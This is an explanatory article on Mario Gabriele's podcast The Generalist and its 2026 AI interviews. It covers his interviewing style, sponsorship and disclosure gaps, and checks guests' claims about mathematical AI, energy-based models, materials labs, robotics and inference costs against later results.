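# The Generalist Podcast: Mario Gabriele's Interviews on Artificial Intelligence

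## What the podcast is and how Gabriele interviews

Mario Gabriele, a writer and venture investor, hosts *The Generalist*, an interview podcast about technology. It began in April 2025 and had 54 episodes by late November 2026. Gabriele talks to one guest at a time, occasionally two, and most conversations last 45 to 80 minutes. The show has covered drug discovery and the electric grid, but artificial intelligence dominated it in 2026. Nine of the thirteen interviews released from late February to late April and from late September to mid-November that year were with people who build or fund AI.

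The podcast grew out of a newsletter of the same name. *The next evolution of the Internet Newsletter* (Danco, 2021) describes a publication that Gabriele mostly wrote and curated himself, with guest writers for recurring segments such as The S-1 Club, in which investors and operators analyzed the filings of technology companies about to go public. By March 2025 the newsletter had more than 132,000 subscribers, according to World of DaaS's *Mario Gabriele* (2025), and Gabriele was also running Generalist Capital, a fund for early-stage companies. F4 Fund's investor directory, *Generalist Capital Research*, dates the fund to 2022 and lists its usual investment as $50,000 to $300,000. F4 says part of the fund's pitch is that Gabriele's storytelling helps founders attract capital, staff and customers. In early 2026 he also became a partner at the venture firm Hummingbird, according to the podcaster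 jdahl in *Reality is Story-Shaped*, so he earns part of his living by investing in the kind of people he interviews.

Gabriele announced the podcast on The Generalist's website one day before the first episode, an interview with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman released on April 8, 2025. The announcement also links to an "audio version of The Generalist", an older, separate product that was a spoken version of the newsletter. People who date the podcast to 2024 or earlier may be thinking of that product. Gabriele promised a weekly show but released 54 episodes in 84 weeks, or about two every three weeks. By the autumn of 2026, the gap between episodes had grown to about two weeks.

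### The founding premise

The show is based on a remark that people usually credit to the novelist William Gibson, that the future is already here but unevenly distributed. Gabriele wrote in the launch post that instead of guessing about the future, one should "find the pocket in which it already exists and extrapolate outward". His examples included robots that fold clothes, AI systems that fold proteins, and people who use the web through brain-computer interfaces. To show how far extrapolation might go, he listed technologies that had arrived in the lifetime of Inah Canabarro Lucas, a 116-year-old Brazilian nun who was then the oldest living person, including television, refrigeration, barcodes, GPS and the internet.

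This is partly right. A working prototype shows that a technology is possible, and someone who has used one for a year knows where it breaks. But whether the technology spreads also depends on cost, reliability, regulation and demand. Lucas also lived through passenger airships and Concorde, which worked and carried paying customers but still disappeared. They are missing from Gabriele's list because he drew it up from technologies that survived. The list does include space travel alongside refrigeration, but more than sixty years after the first crewed spaceflight, only a handful of people live in orbit, while most kitchens in rich countries have a refrigerator. The first slate of episodes also included fusion power. Physicists have produced fusion in laboratories for decades, but it does not yet power any homes.

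Most of the guests have a financial stake in the technology they discuss. The launch post named nine coming guests, and eight were founders or investors; the exception was Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry. In the nine AI interviews from 2026, every guest had founded the company under discussion except Jaan Tallinn, who was an early investor in two of the leading AI laboratories. These guests know the existing technology well, but they also raise money, hire staff and win customers because people believe it will spread. Their forecasts may still be right, and Tallinn argues against his own financial interest, but listeners have good reason to trust these guests much more on what already exists than on how far it will go.

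### What Gabriele asks

Gabriele publishes each interview in *The Generalist* with a description and a list of chapters with their starting times. Readers can use these lists to work out his interviewing habits and their timing. The last column below counts only chapters whose titles refer to the ethics, safety or dangers of AI.

| Guest | Work | Date (2026) | Length | Time in such chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
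| Eve Bodnia | Logical Intelligence, reasoning models | February 24 | 68 min | none |
| Karol Hausman | Physical Intelligence, software for robots | March 17 | 74 min | none |
| Vincent Weisser | Prime Intellect, open tools for training AI | March 24 | 79 min | none |
| Tudor Achim | Harmonic, mathematical AI | April 14 | 65 min | none |
| Liam Fedus and Dogus Cubuk | Periodic Labs, AI for new materials | September 29 | 59 min | none |
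| Jaan Tallinn | Investor and funder of AI safety work | October 8 | 67 min | about 33 min |
| Pete Florence | Generalist, AI for robots (a separate company from the podcast) | October 20 | 65 min | 1 min 50 s |
| Joon Sung Park | Simile, simulations of real people | November 3 | 70 min | 1 min 14 s |
| Tuhin Srivastava | Baseten, running AI models for other firms | November 17 | 44 min | none |

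The chapter titles and descriptions use some terms without explaining them. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next; the systems behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train or run AI models. Inference, which is Srivastava's business, means running a trained model to answer requests. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are public. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so.

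All nine interviews cover the guest's background. Bodnia talks about meeting the reclusive mathematician Grigori Perelman, Achim about competitive piano, and Tallinn about growing up in Soviet-occupied Estonia. The spring episodes spend a long time on this. Achim's conversation reaches the breakthroughs behind mathematical AI only at 22:55, after about nineteen minutes on music, early obsessions, a job at Quora, an abandoned doctorate and a self-driving car company. Bodnia's gets to the flaw she sees in today's models at 29:03, and the two chapters that explain her alternative and compare it with LLMs take six minutes in total. By the autumn Gabriele had changed the order. Four of the five autumn interviews open with the company and its product and cover the guest's life later, at 20:30 in Florence's case.

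The middle of an episode covers how the product works and how the company runs. Gabriele walks through one customer's dealings with Simile, and through a single loop of experiments at Periodic Labs. He asked Florence, the Periodic founders and Anil Varanasi, who runs a computer-networking company, what they build themselves and what they buy. Hiring comes up at least as often. Forecasts get less time than one might expect from the episode titles. The chapter on when AI will overtake human mathematicians lasts 64 seconds, although Gabriele put Achim's answer in large type at the top of the episode's page.

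Gabriele also asked Achim what he has been wrong about. That chapter lasts 59 seconds and leads directly into what Achim is best at. None of the other eight chapter lists has a similar entry. Other guests do discuss mistakes, but as part of the history of a business. Zach Dell, who runs a home-battery company, discusses a bad hardware decision, and Varanasi discusses scrapping 18 months of work.

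The conversations become more casual again toward the end. Six of the nine interviews close with a segment Gabriele calls "Final meditations", and two of the others close with a discussion of books. He asked Srivastava which book he would assign to everyone, and Srivastava chose *Breakneck*. Gabriele also likes to talk about art, and he and Tallinn spent more than nine minutes on dance, music and films.

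These interviews portray guests well but test their claims less well, because Gabriele seldom gives a chapter to a critic's or competitor's case. The closest examples are a minute and a half on Periodic's competitors and three minutes with Tallinn on the people who dismiss his worries. Sometimes the links below an episode include an objection. For Achim's episode, which has a chapter on whether AI can make art with true intent, Gabriele linked to a *New Yorker* essay arguing that AI won't make art.

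### Gabriele on getting people to talk

On April 10, 2026, Gabriele published an essay in *The Generalist* called "The Secret Art of Elicitation", about *Confidential*, a 1999 book by a former spy named John Nolan. The essay opens with Hanns Scharff, an interrogator for the German air force in the Second World War who took captured pilots for walks and chatted with them. On one walk, Scharff got useful information from a pilot without asking a question. He remarked that a chemical shortage must be why American tracer bullets had begun to leave white smoke instead of red, and the pilot corrected him, explaining that the color changed to warn a pilot that ammunition was low.

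Nolan calls this elicitation, which means avoiding direct questions and keeping the conversation casual so that the source shares information with little suspicion, even days later. He distinguishes it from interrogation, where the source has not admitted to knowing anything, and from interviewing, where the source has more or less admitted to knowing something and knows who is asking and why. By those definitions, the podcast is interviewing. Gabriele still recommends Nolan's techniques for any conversation, and thinks people should learn to notice when someone is using them.

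Gabriele made similar remarks the same month to jdahl, who paraphrased them. He tries to approach people as a student, with childlike openness. He distrusts polished stories and wonders what the teller has left out. He also thinks every conversation, including a podcast, has a "metagame" beneath the visible one. According to jdahl, Hummingbird focuses mainly on getting founders to open up and show the odder sides of their personalities.

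A list of chapters doesn't show how much Gabriele uses this approach in his interviews, but the long biographical openings and the scarcity of confrontation are consistent with it. It is a sensible way to find out what someone knows or is like, which is what an investor in very young companies needs. It is less suited to predictions. Scharff only had to get the pilot talking, because the pilot already knew the answer about the tracers. A founder talking about 2030 doesn't know the answer, however relaxed the conversation, so the host has to push by asking what would change the founder's mind, what they predicted last time, and who disagrees and why.

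### Time spent on risk

The Tallinn interview is mostly about the danger that advanced AI poses to humanity. This subject takes up 33 minutes, half the episode, or 46 minutes counting the chapters on his investments, rival approaches to AI and computation as a worldview.

The other eight interviews total nearly nine hours, and the chapters with ethics or safety in their titles add up to about three minutes. The one in Florence's interview, from 50:52 to 52:42, covers geopolitics, safety and alignment. Park's company builds digital twins of real people so that businesses can predict how customers will react. The chapter on the ethics of that runs from 14:20 to 15:34 and is followed by seven minutes about art.

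Those figures understate the true amount, perhaps by a lot, because chapter titles can leave out what a guest discusses. Weisser's interview is titled "Why One Superintelligence Is More Dangerous Than a Thousand" (superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), and the quotation at the top of its page is about what he considers the biggest risk. Yet none of its seventeen chapter titles mentions danger, risk or safety, and the argument is presumably in the eight-minute chapter "Why open source models matter". The description of Bodnia's episode includes her view that humans must keep setting the constraints for advanced AI, but no chapter title reflects it. Park spends eight minutes on trust and how Simile collects data, where privacy almost certainly comes up. Titles can also make the amount look too high, since the only chapter in Hausman's interview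 with "risk" in its title is about selling a product too early.

Even after these corrections, Gabriele's attention to risk varies with the guest. He discusses it at length with those who already have a theory of it, especially Tallinn and Weisser. With founders who work on robots, materials or inference, he covers it briefly or not at all.

### Sponsors and investments

Advertising paid for at least part of the show in the spring of 2026. Gabriele thanked two or three "partners" in each of the eight episode descriptions from late February to late April. Seven mention Brex, a corporate finance company, and five mention Granola, an app for meeting notes. The other sponsors were Persona, Rippling, Guru, Ahrefs and a seller of .tech web addresses. The five autumn descriptions in Gabriele's feed name no sponsors and give only a contact address for potential ones, and those episodes' introductions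 are shorter by about a minute or more. None of the guests in the nine AI interviews came from a sponsor, so the sponsors are a smaller concern than Gabriele's own investments.

The launch post from The Generalist ends with a notice that its work may feature companies in which Generalist Capital or the author has invested. Listeners can't tell from this notice which interviews, if any, involve a conflict of interest, and none of the descriptions of the nine AI episodes mentions a stake or rules one out.

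The notice also dates from ten months before Gabriele announced that he was joining Hummingbird, and it doesn't include that firm's holdings. This omission may already have mattered on April 21, 2026, when he interviewed Viswa Colluru, the founder of the drug-discovery company Enveda. An investor directory, Gilion's *Hummingbird Ventures*, lists Enveda among Hummingbird's investments, but the description of the interview doesn't mention the connection. The directory is second-hand evidence, and Gabriele may have disclosed the connection in the recording, but one line in the description would have made it clear.

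## What guests said AI can and cannot do

Six of the founders Gabriele interviewed in 2026 have built companies on the idea that training an LLM on ever more text will not be enough, but they disagree about what is missing. Tudor Achim of Harmonic would add a program that checks every answer, while Eve Bodnia of Logical Intelligence wants a different kind of model. Liam Fedus and Dogus Cubuk of Periodic Labs would add a laboratory, and Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence and Pete Florence of Generalist would add data from physical work. Because each founder sells what they say is missing, it helps to compare their claims with results from the autumn of 2026.

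The best LLMs already learn from more than text. They first learn to predict text, and developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is adjusted toward those that score well. For early chatbots, much of the score came from people picking the better of two replies. Fedus led this later stage of training at OpenAI. He sees a basic weakness in that method, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), because a score learned from preferences is not sensitive to whether the mathematics, code or facts are correct.

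### Achim's answer: check everything

Answers can be checked more reliably in mathematics. Achim has talked about breaking things down into small logical steps that other people can verify, which is a fair working definition of reasoning at Harmonic. The company's system, Aristotle, uses formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof or program step by step against fixed logical rules. Those rules come from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs.

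The process runs roughly like this:

1. The system translates a problem from ordinary language into a precise statement in Lean.
2. The model writes a candidate proof, often by way of lemmas, which are smaller results that lead to the main one.
3. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks that every step follows from the premises and the accepted rules.
4. Training rewards proofs that pass, which makes the model more likely to write similar ones.
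5. The improved model tries more problems, including ones that no human has attempted, and its successes become new training data.

To prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, a model can write them as 2*m* and 2*n* and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). If it writes the sum as 2*mn* instead, the proof checker's kernel rejects the step, and users never see the mistake.

This is why Achim calls hallucinations, the confident errors of AI models, a source of creativity. In a February 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, another AI podcast, he said they let a model "explore something that has never been encoded by a human". Simple arithmetic supports him. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The 297 or so failures waste only computing time if a checker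 can reject them, but otherwise someone has to find about three good proofs among 300 that may all look plausible.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the person intended. If the translation in step 1 is wrong, the result is a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Gabriele spent 70 seconds on this problem, in an episode with a chapter that describes Aristotle as the "world's first always-correct mathematical agent".

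Aristotle reached gold-medal level in 2025 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Gabriele's episode description mistakenly dates this to July 2024. The abstract of a talk by Achim at SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, gives 2025, as does The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level that year without the formal checker that Aristotle used, by having their models reason at greater length in chains of thought.

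### Testing Achim's forecast

In the episode released on April 14, 2026, Achim told Gabriele that AI would be better than human mathematicians at "any specific mathematical task" within two or three years. He disagreed with people who expected it to take a decade.

Much of it came true within eight months. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its top tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

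On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859.

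Achim's forecast looks too cautious for problems that someone has already stated precisely. But "any specific mathematical task" also includes deciding which questions deserve years of work, inventing definitions that make later proofs short, and explaining results to other mathematicians. The Lean kernel can't score those tasks, and a list of solved problems can't show that AI does them better than people. Because the forecast covers "any" task, it would be false if people stayed ahead at even one until 2029.

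The way the results were produced gives less support to Harmonic's strategy. Vlad Tenev, Achim's co-founder, said in the February interview that formal methods had won the debate with informal ones. Yet OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in early October, and only some of them came with Lean proofs, according to 机器之心. Much of the discovery was made through informal reasoning, and formal proofs were often added afterward as a check. Aristotle itself combines the two, with an informal component that proposes lemmas.

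### Bodnia's alternative to the LLM

Bodnia thinks LLMs recombine patterns in language and are structurally incapable of genuine reasoning, according to the description on *Everyone is betting on bigger LLMs*, The Generalist's page for her February 2026 episode. She told Gabriele that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should plan, predict, produce new knowledge, adapt to its environment and be cheap. "It should reason, it should not mimic," she said, in a quote that appears at the top of the page.

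She gives a more usable definition of reasoning in Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), which she wrote with Boris Hanin, a Princeton professor who advises the company. The paper defines reasoning as "adaptive planning," which means finding a path from a starting point to a goal without breaking any constraints, and repairing the plan when something goes wrong. To do this well, a system needs to score unfinished plans, because a score given only at the end doesn't show which step to fix.

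An energy-based model supplies that score. It takes a problem *x* and a candidate answer *y* and returns a number *E*(*x*, *y*), called the energy, which is low when the answer fits the problem and high when it doesn't. Solving the problem means finding the *y* with the lowest energy.

For example, one small puzzle is to fill a two-by-two grid, with a 1 already in the top left corner, so that every row and column contains a 1 and a 2. The energy is the number of rows and columns that contain a repeat.

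| Candidate (top row / bottom row) | Where a number repeats | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 / 1 1 | both rows, both columns | 4 |
| 1 2 / 2 2 | bottom row, right column | 2 |
| 1 2 / 2 1 | nowhere | 0 |

The second candidate's two faults meet in the bottom right cell, so the score shows both that the answer is wrong and where to repair it. Changing that cell to 1 brings the energy to zero.

The rules in this toy example are written by hand, but Kona, Logical Intelligence's model, has to learn its energy function from data. Kona also works with continuous numbers instead of whole numbers, so it can calculate which small change would lower the energy most and make that change. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Bodnia and Hanin argue that fixing an early mistake usually means regenerating much of what followed.

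### The Sudoku demonstration

According to the description of Bodnia's episode, Kona solved "a complex reasoning task" for about $4 of computing, against an estimated $15,000 for the leading LLMs. The task was Sudoku, which involves filling a nine-by-nine grid so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that after about a week of public use, Kona had solved 96.2% of the hard puzzles, in about a third of a second each. The LLMs solved 2% overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%.

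The $4 paid for about 1.1 hours of computing, in which Kona solved nearly 13,000 puzzles. By that date the LLMs had cost around $11,000, mostly for Anthropic's Claude models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Logical Intelligence used the price of running the chips for its own model and the prices charged to customers for the LLMs, and it added together the bills for several LLMs. Neither figure includes training. Kona would probably still be far cheaper on a fair comparison, but the ratio of nearly 4,000 to 1 doesn't measure how much more efficient its design is.

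The company also stopped the LLMs from running code. Logical Intelligence says on its demonstration page, *KONA 1.0*, that public LLMs would otherwise "cheat" by writing a brute-force search in Python. That rule is reasonable for testing what a model can do internally, but it makes the test a poor guide to what a customer should buy, because a customer with a Sudoku problem would let the LLM write the program. Kona had also learned Sudoku specifically, while the company had given the LLMs no extra Sudoku training. Logical Intelligence says that Kona learned the constraints without seeing solved puzzles and that giving the LLMs practice would have tested memory, but the test still compared a specialist with generalists.

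Other designs do well at Sudoku too. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung built a tiny network that repeatedly refines its solution and beats large LLMs at the game, as *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles* explains. The AI company Pathway reports that its own design, which also handles language, scored 97.4% on about 250,000 very hard puzzles. So the ability to revise a whole answer before committing to it may be what matters, and an energy score is only one way to get it.

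Logical Intelligence concludes from this test that LLMs have an "inherent structural limitation" that more computing can't remove. One task can't support that conclusion, because it shows only that a handful of models, without their usual tools, mostly failed at one kind of puzzle in early 2026. Establishing a structural limit would require an argument that covers every LLM, including ones trained differently. The argument given is that LLMs can't easily go back, but a model that can't erase a token can still write "that was wrong" and try again. Fedus recalls that the first reasoning models to handle his private quantum mechanics question impressed him partly because they corrected themselves.

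In a January 2026 press release that SpaceDaily carried, Bodnia said Kona showed the first credible signs of general intelligence, if that means reasoning across domains, learning from error and improving without retraining for each task. A model that has learned Sudoku meets at most one of those conditions. The episode description mentions "spontaneous knowledge transfer" in a model with only 16 million parameters, which would be more relevant, but it gives no test or score.

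### Can LLMs extrapolate?

According to the description, Bodnia believes that LLMs, even at larger scale, can't truly extrapolate, which means reaching correct answers beyond the examples they learned from. The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a good test of this claim, provided that LLMs produced it.

Most of these mathematical results did come from large language models (LLMs). GPT-6 Astra, which completed the top tier of FrontierMath, is a general-purpose language model. OpenAI attributes all 722 of its October manuscripts to one unreleased internal model, and says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking mode. In September, an internal OpenAI model directed about ten thousand agents for some 88 hours to produce a proof related to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's leading models are LLMs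 trained further with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and nothing suggests that these internal models were of a different kind. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence because "found with AI" leaves open how much people contributed.

These results contradict one part of Bodnia's claim, that a system built on an LLM can't produce knowledge that was absent from its training text. No proof of the Unique Games Conjecture existed for a model to copy. The proof recombines known steps, but so does every human proof. If that ruled out extrapolation, nobody would ever have extrapolated in mathematics.

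The results don't refute other parts of her position. The successful models had learned from rewards as well as from text, so she may be right that predicting text is insufficient by itself. They also differed from the February models in more than size, so the results don't show that scale alone explains their success. Theorems also don't settle her separate claim about efficiency on problems with many constraints, such as chip design or power grids. Rerunning the Sudoku test with the autumn models would help, especially if computing were measured the same way for both sides.

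Her company uses LLMs for coordination and for communicating with people, so it is less hostile to them than the episode title suggests. The company's near-perfect score on PutnamBench, a test of formal mathematics, came from Aleph, a system that coordinates Kona, LLMs and other tools.

### Why materials are harder than theorems

Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that by 2030 "we will have theoretical explanations for everything, basically". He expected perhaps five theories that unify quantum mechanics and general relativity, and then very high-energy experiments to find out which is right, since mathematics alone can't settle that. Fedus and Cubuk have built Periodic Labs around experimental testing. One chapter of their September 2026 episode explains why "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence could solve scientific problems by thought alone, falls short.

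They want to build what they call synthesis superintelligence, a system that proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment to test it and learns from the outcome. Their first target is a high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance at temperatures well above those ordinary superconductors need. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* describes a first laboratory based on powder synthesis, a cheap and general way of making solid materials. The AI proposes a compound and a recipe, with help from quantum-mechanical calculations. The laboratory mixes and heats the powders, then measures the product. The results, including failures, go back into the system and shape the next recipe.

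Measurement is itself hard. X-ray diffraction, a standard method, uses the angles at which X-rays scatter from a crystal to work out the spacing of its atoms. When a sample contains several compounds, their patterns overlap, and someone has to work out which compounds are present. In mid-September Periodic released Neon, a model of about a trillion parameters trained further on the laboratory's own data, to interpret these patterns. Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. This supports the founders' view that laboratory data helps, though the test was close to what Neon trained on. A fuller test of the loop would be whether Periodic can repeatedly make a useful new material.

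Achim can test many attempts far faster than researchers looking for new materials can. Three hundred attempts at a proof can run in parallel, and Lean checks each one with little computation, while three hundred attempts at a material take most of a year at one furnace run a day. Failed experiments are also harder to interpret. A proof that Lean rejects is wrong, but a sample may fail to superconduct because the compound is hopeless, the furnace was too hot, or the powder was impure. 机器之心 writes that no formal system can replace the experiment when the question is whether an alloy will crack at high temperature.

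In an earlier interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, Tenev and Achim expected AI's skill in mathematics to carry over to other fields, since people who are good at mathematics often do well in other quantitative fields. Fedus is doubtful. In No Priors' *AI for Atoms*, an April 2026 interview, he said a system can be world-class in mathematics and resemble a bad high school student in a neighboring subject. Cubuk also distinguishes winning Olympiad medals from doing science in Latitude Media's *Inside a 300 million bet on AI for materials discovery*. The rush of proofs a week after their episode fits the founders' account of why mathematics went first. It doesn't show how far behind materials science will be, and better models could shorten that lag by choosing better experiments.

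### Robots: data, reliability and a single demonstration

Hausman and Florence are the guests most comfortable relying on scale. Both think the approach that worked for language can work for robots if the data comes from the physical world. Hausman thinks a lack of intelligence holds robots back more than their mechanics do. By intelligence, he means a robot's ability to learn, generalize and deal with its surroundings. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* (January 2026), he argued that robots with simple grippers could have been chopping vegetables years ago, but "we don't have the intelligence to operate these robots".

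The data is hard to get because the internet holds an enormous supply of text but no comparable record of how hard to squeeze a tomato. Simulation helps only so far, since the physical world is "far harder to simulate than it is to describe", according to The Generalist's page for Hausman's episode. Hausman hopes that working robots will collect the data that trains better ones. Florence's company already has a great deal of data, mostly from people handling objects. By April 2026 it had more than 500,000 hours, and its GEN-1 model raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese report from August 2026.

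The same report covers GEN-1.5, the model that opens Florence's October episode. A person performs a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of hand-held grippers. The robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions, without any change to the model's parameters. In another experiment, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with the banana. When given a dustpan, the robot used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan and then tipped them into the bowl, which nobody had taught it to do.

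A few seconds of demonstration can't teach a robot how to grasp. The company says the demonstration reminds the model of something it can almost do already, so most of the learning happened over those hundreds of thousands of hours. The demonstration makes the goal more precise. The roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) points out in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that "put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels face, while a demonstration includes both. This is a good argument against relying on text alone, even for a robot that understands language perfectly.

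Reliability is harder to judge from a demonstration. Hausman thinks robots need far more of it than language models do, and small error rates add up quickly. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 82% of the time. To complete 99% of such jobs, it needs to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. That is impressive for a model that wasn't made for robots, and it suggests that general training carries over to movement better than Hausman's emphasis on physical data implies. But the simulation leaves out much of what Hausman finds difficult.

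In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind announced that it had tested its specialized models on production lines at Mercedes-Benz, where a humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The tasks were too different to attribute the gap between 61% and 96% to physical data. A 96% success rate is still low for a factory. At one part a minute, it means more than two failures an hour, each of which a person or another machine has to notice and fix.

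## How guests expect AI companies to make money

Tuhin Srivastava, co-founder and chief executive of Baseten, calls inference AI's "final market", according to Gabriele's *Why inference is harder than you think* (2026), the description of their November episode. He expects spending on running models to grow as AI spreads through the economy. Baseten has a commercial interest in that prediction because it runs models for other companies, including the coding company Cursor and the medical AI companies Abridge and OpenEvidence. Baseten spent three years on other products, then dropped them in about six weeks to concentrate on an inference engine it had been giving away. Investors recently put in $1.5 billion and valued the company at $13 billion.

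### The cost of a million tokens

A company can pay a developer such as OpenAI for each token, or it can run a model of its own on processors that it rents by the hour. In the second case, a million tokens cost

*h* × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × *t* × *u*)

where *h* is the hourly price of a processor, *t* is the number of tokens it produces per second, and *u* is the share of the time it is busy. Some invented figures show how much *u* matters. At $4 an hour and 1,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $1.11 if the processor is always busy and $4.44 if it is busy a quarter of the time, because an idle processor costs as much as a working one.

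Suppose a closed model costs $3 per million tokens, which is also an invented price. Running a model is then cheaper if the processor is busy more than 37% of the time. A company whose customers all work the same 40-hour week can't reach that level, because those hours are only 24% of the week. The savings must also cover wages. In this example, each fully busy processor saves about $4,900 a month, so it takes more than four of them to pay for one engineer who costs $20,000 a month.

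Baseten can improve every number in the formula. Better software raises *t*, and a choice of 20 clouds helps it find a lower *h*. Sharing processors among customers with different busy hours raises *u*.

Gabriele and Srivastava also discuss "owned intelligence", in which a customer replaces a rented closed model with its own. The customer first builds a product on the closed model and collects examples of good and bad answers. It then fine-tunes an open-weight model (trains it further) on those examples for that one job, and pays Baseten to run the result. A small model that does one job well can be cheaper and faster than a large general one, and no supplier can withdraw it. The venture firm Sequoia Capital has also published a how-to guide to the idea, called "Own Your Intelligence".

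The customer owns only the model's parameters. It still rents the processors and Baseten's software, and it has to repeat the fine-tuning when a better open model comes out. Private models also make it harder for customers to share processors, because a processor has to load a customer's model before it can answer that customer's requests, so a customer with uneven demand may still pay for idle time.

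According to the description, the shortage of compute may be the largest constraint on AI's growth. In the example above, a rise in *h* from $4 to $6 moves the break-even point from 37% to 56%. That would keep more customers on closed models, unless the prices of those models rose too. But a shortage also makes Baseten more useful to anyone who can't find processors on their own.

I find Srivastava's claim convincing about demand, since every AI product has to run a model, but less so about profit. If the price of a token fell by 90% while use grew fivefold, total spending would halve. The cloud companies that rent processors to Baseten can also sell inference themselves.

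### Whether AI favors incumbents

Roelof Botha, then managing partner of Sequoia Capital, argued in The Generalist's *Lessons from 20 Years of Venture Capital* (2025) that AI may favor incumbents, which already have customers, data and a way to reach buyers, over startups. His main reason was that AI "doesn't fundamentally present a new distribution opportunity". The internet and the smartphone gave newcomers new ways to reach people, and a company that was good at mobile could overtake one stuck on the desktop. With AI, a nimble incumbent can use the same models as a startup and add its own data and customers.

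Botha may benefit from this view even though he invests in startups, because Sequoia also keeps shares in companies after they go public. He has also long worked with Natera, the genetic-testing company he and Gabriele discussed as an example. Natera tests half of all pregnancies in America, by his account, and combines LLMs with health and genetic data that a newcomer would take years to collect.

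A new channel matters less than Botha thought when a product is new enough that people go looking for it, as the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shows. Their combined annualized revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a full year) had reached $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of December. Neither company had a mass-market product before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and ChatGPT spread through browsers and phones that people already had.

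Those sales show that the market for running models is as large as Srivastava says. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell the use of their own closed models, so a great many customers are still renting the models they use.

The figure doesn't disprove Botha's claim that incumbents would withstand startups better than in earlier waves. Testing it would require knowing how much business the incumbents have lost. Google is an incumbent that builds leading models itself, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all rent computing to OpenAI, Anthropic or both, so some of the $100 billion goes to incumbents. Farnam Street also argues that the economics favor a few companies with massive budgets for equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic raised such budgets from investors, but most startups can't. Startups that build on the two labs' models now face them as incumbents.

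Botha also warned that fast growth can mislead investors. A company that might once have needed three or four years to reach $100 million in revenue can now do it in twelve months, which leaves less time to see where growth will stop. He cited the flash-sale sites of about fifteen years ago, which grew very quickly but turned out to have a limited market.

He allowed that incumbents have one weakness, the innovator's dilemma, in which a company neglects a new product because it would hurt an old one. In Sequoia Capital's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models*, Bret Taylor argues that for this reason, incumbents find it harder than startups to charge for outcomes instead of subscriptions. Suppose a firm pays $100 a month for each of the 100 support staff who use a program. If AI halves the staff, the program's seller loses $5,000 a month, while a startup that charges for each solved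 complaint loses nothing. Taylor co-founded Sierra, a startup that Sequoia backs, and chairs OpenAI's board, so he gains if customers agree. His argument is still plausible, though it applies mostly to software companies that charge by the user and very little to Natera.

### When to start selling

Karol Hausman's company, Physical Intelligence, is trying to build one model that can control many kinds of robot. According to The Generalist's page for his episode, this approach can work only if the company resists "every commercial pressure pushing you toward specialization". Hausman has raised more than $1 billion, which gives him time to pursue it, but he needs investors to keep believing it is worth the wait.

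His co-founder Sergey Levine gives the economic reason in TWIML AI's *The Robots are Coming*. Each new use of robots currently needs its own company or research laboratory, and a general model would spread that work over many uses. As an invented example, suppose a specialized system costs $50 million per use, while a general model costs $300 million plus $5 million per use. The general model is cheaper from the seventh use onward, so a company that stops at its first three paying customers would not reach the point where it saves money.

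Early customers can also narrow what a model learns. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of their interview, Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg stress that robots need training on varied tasks to cope with unfamiliar ones. A warehouse operator that pays for box-picking wants robots to improve at that task, and engineers who spend a year on it collect a year of data about boxes.

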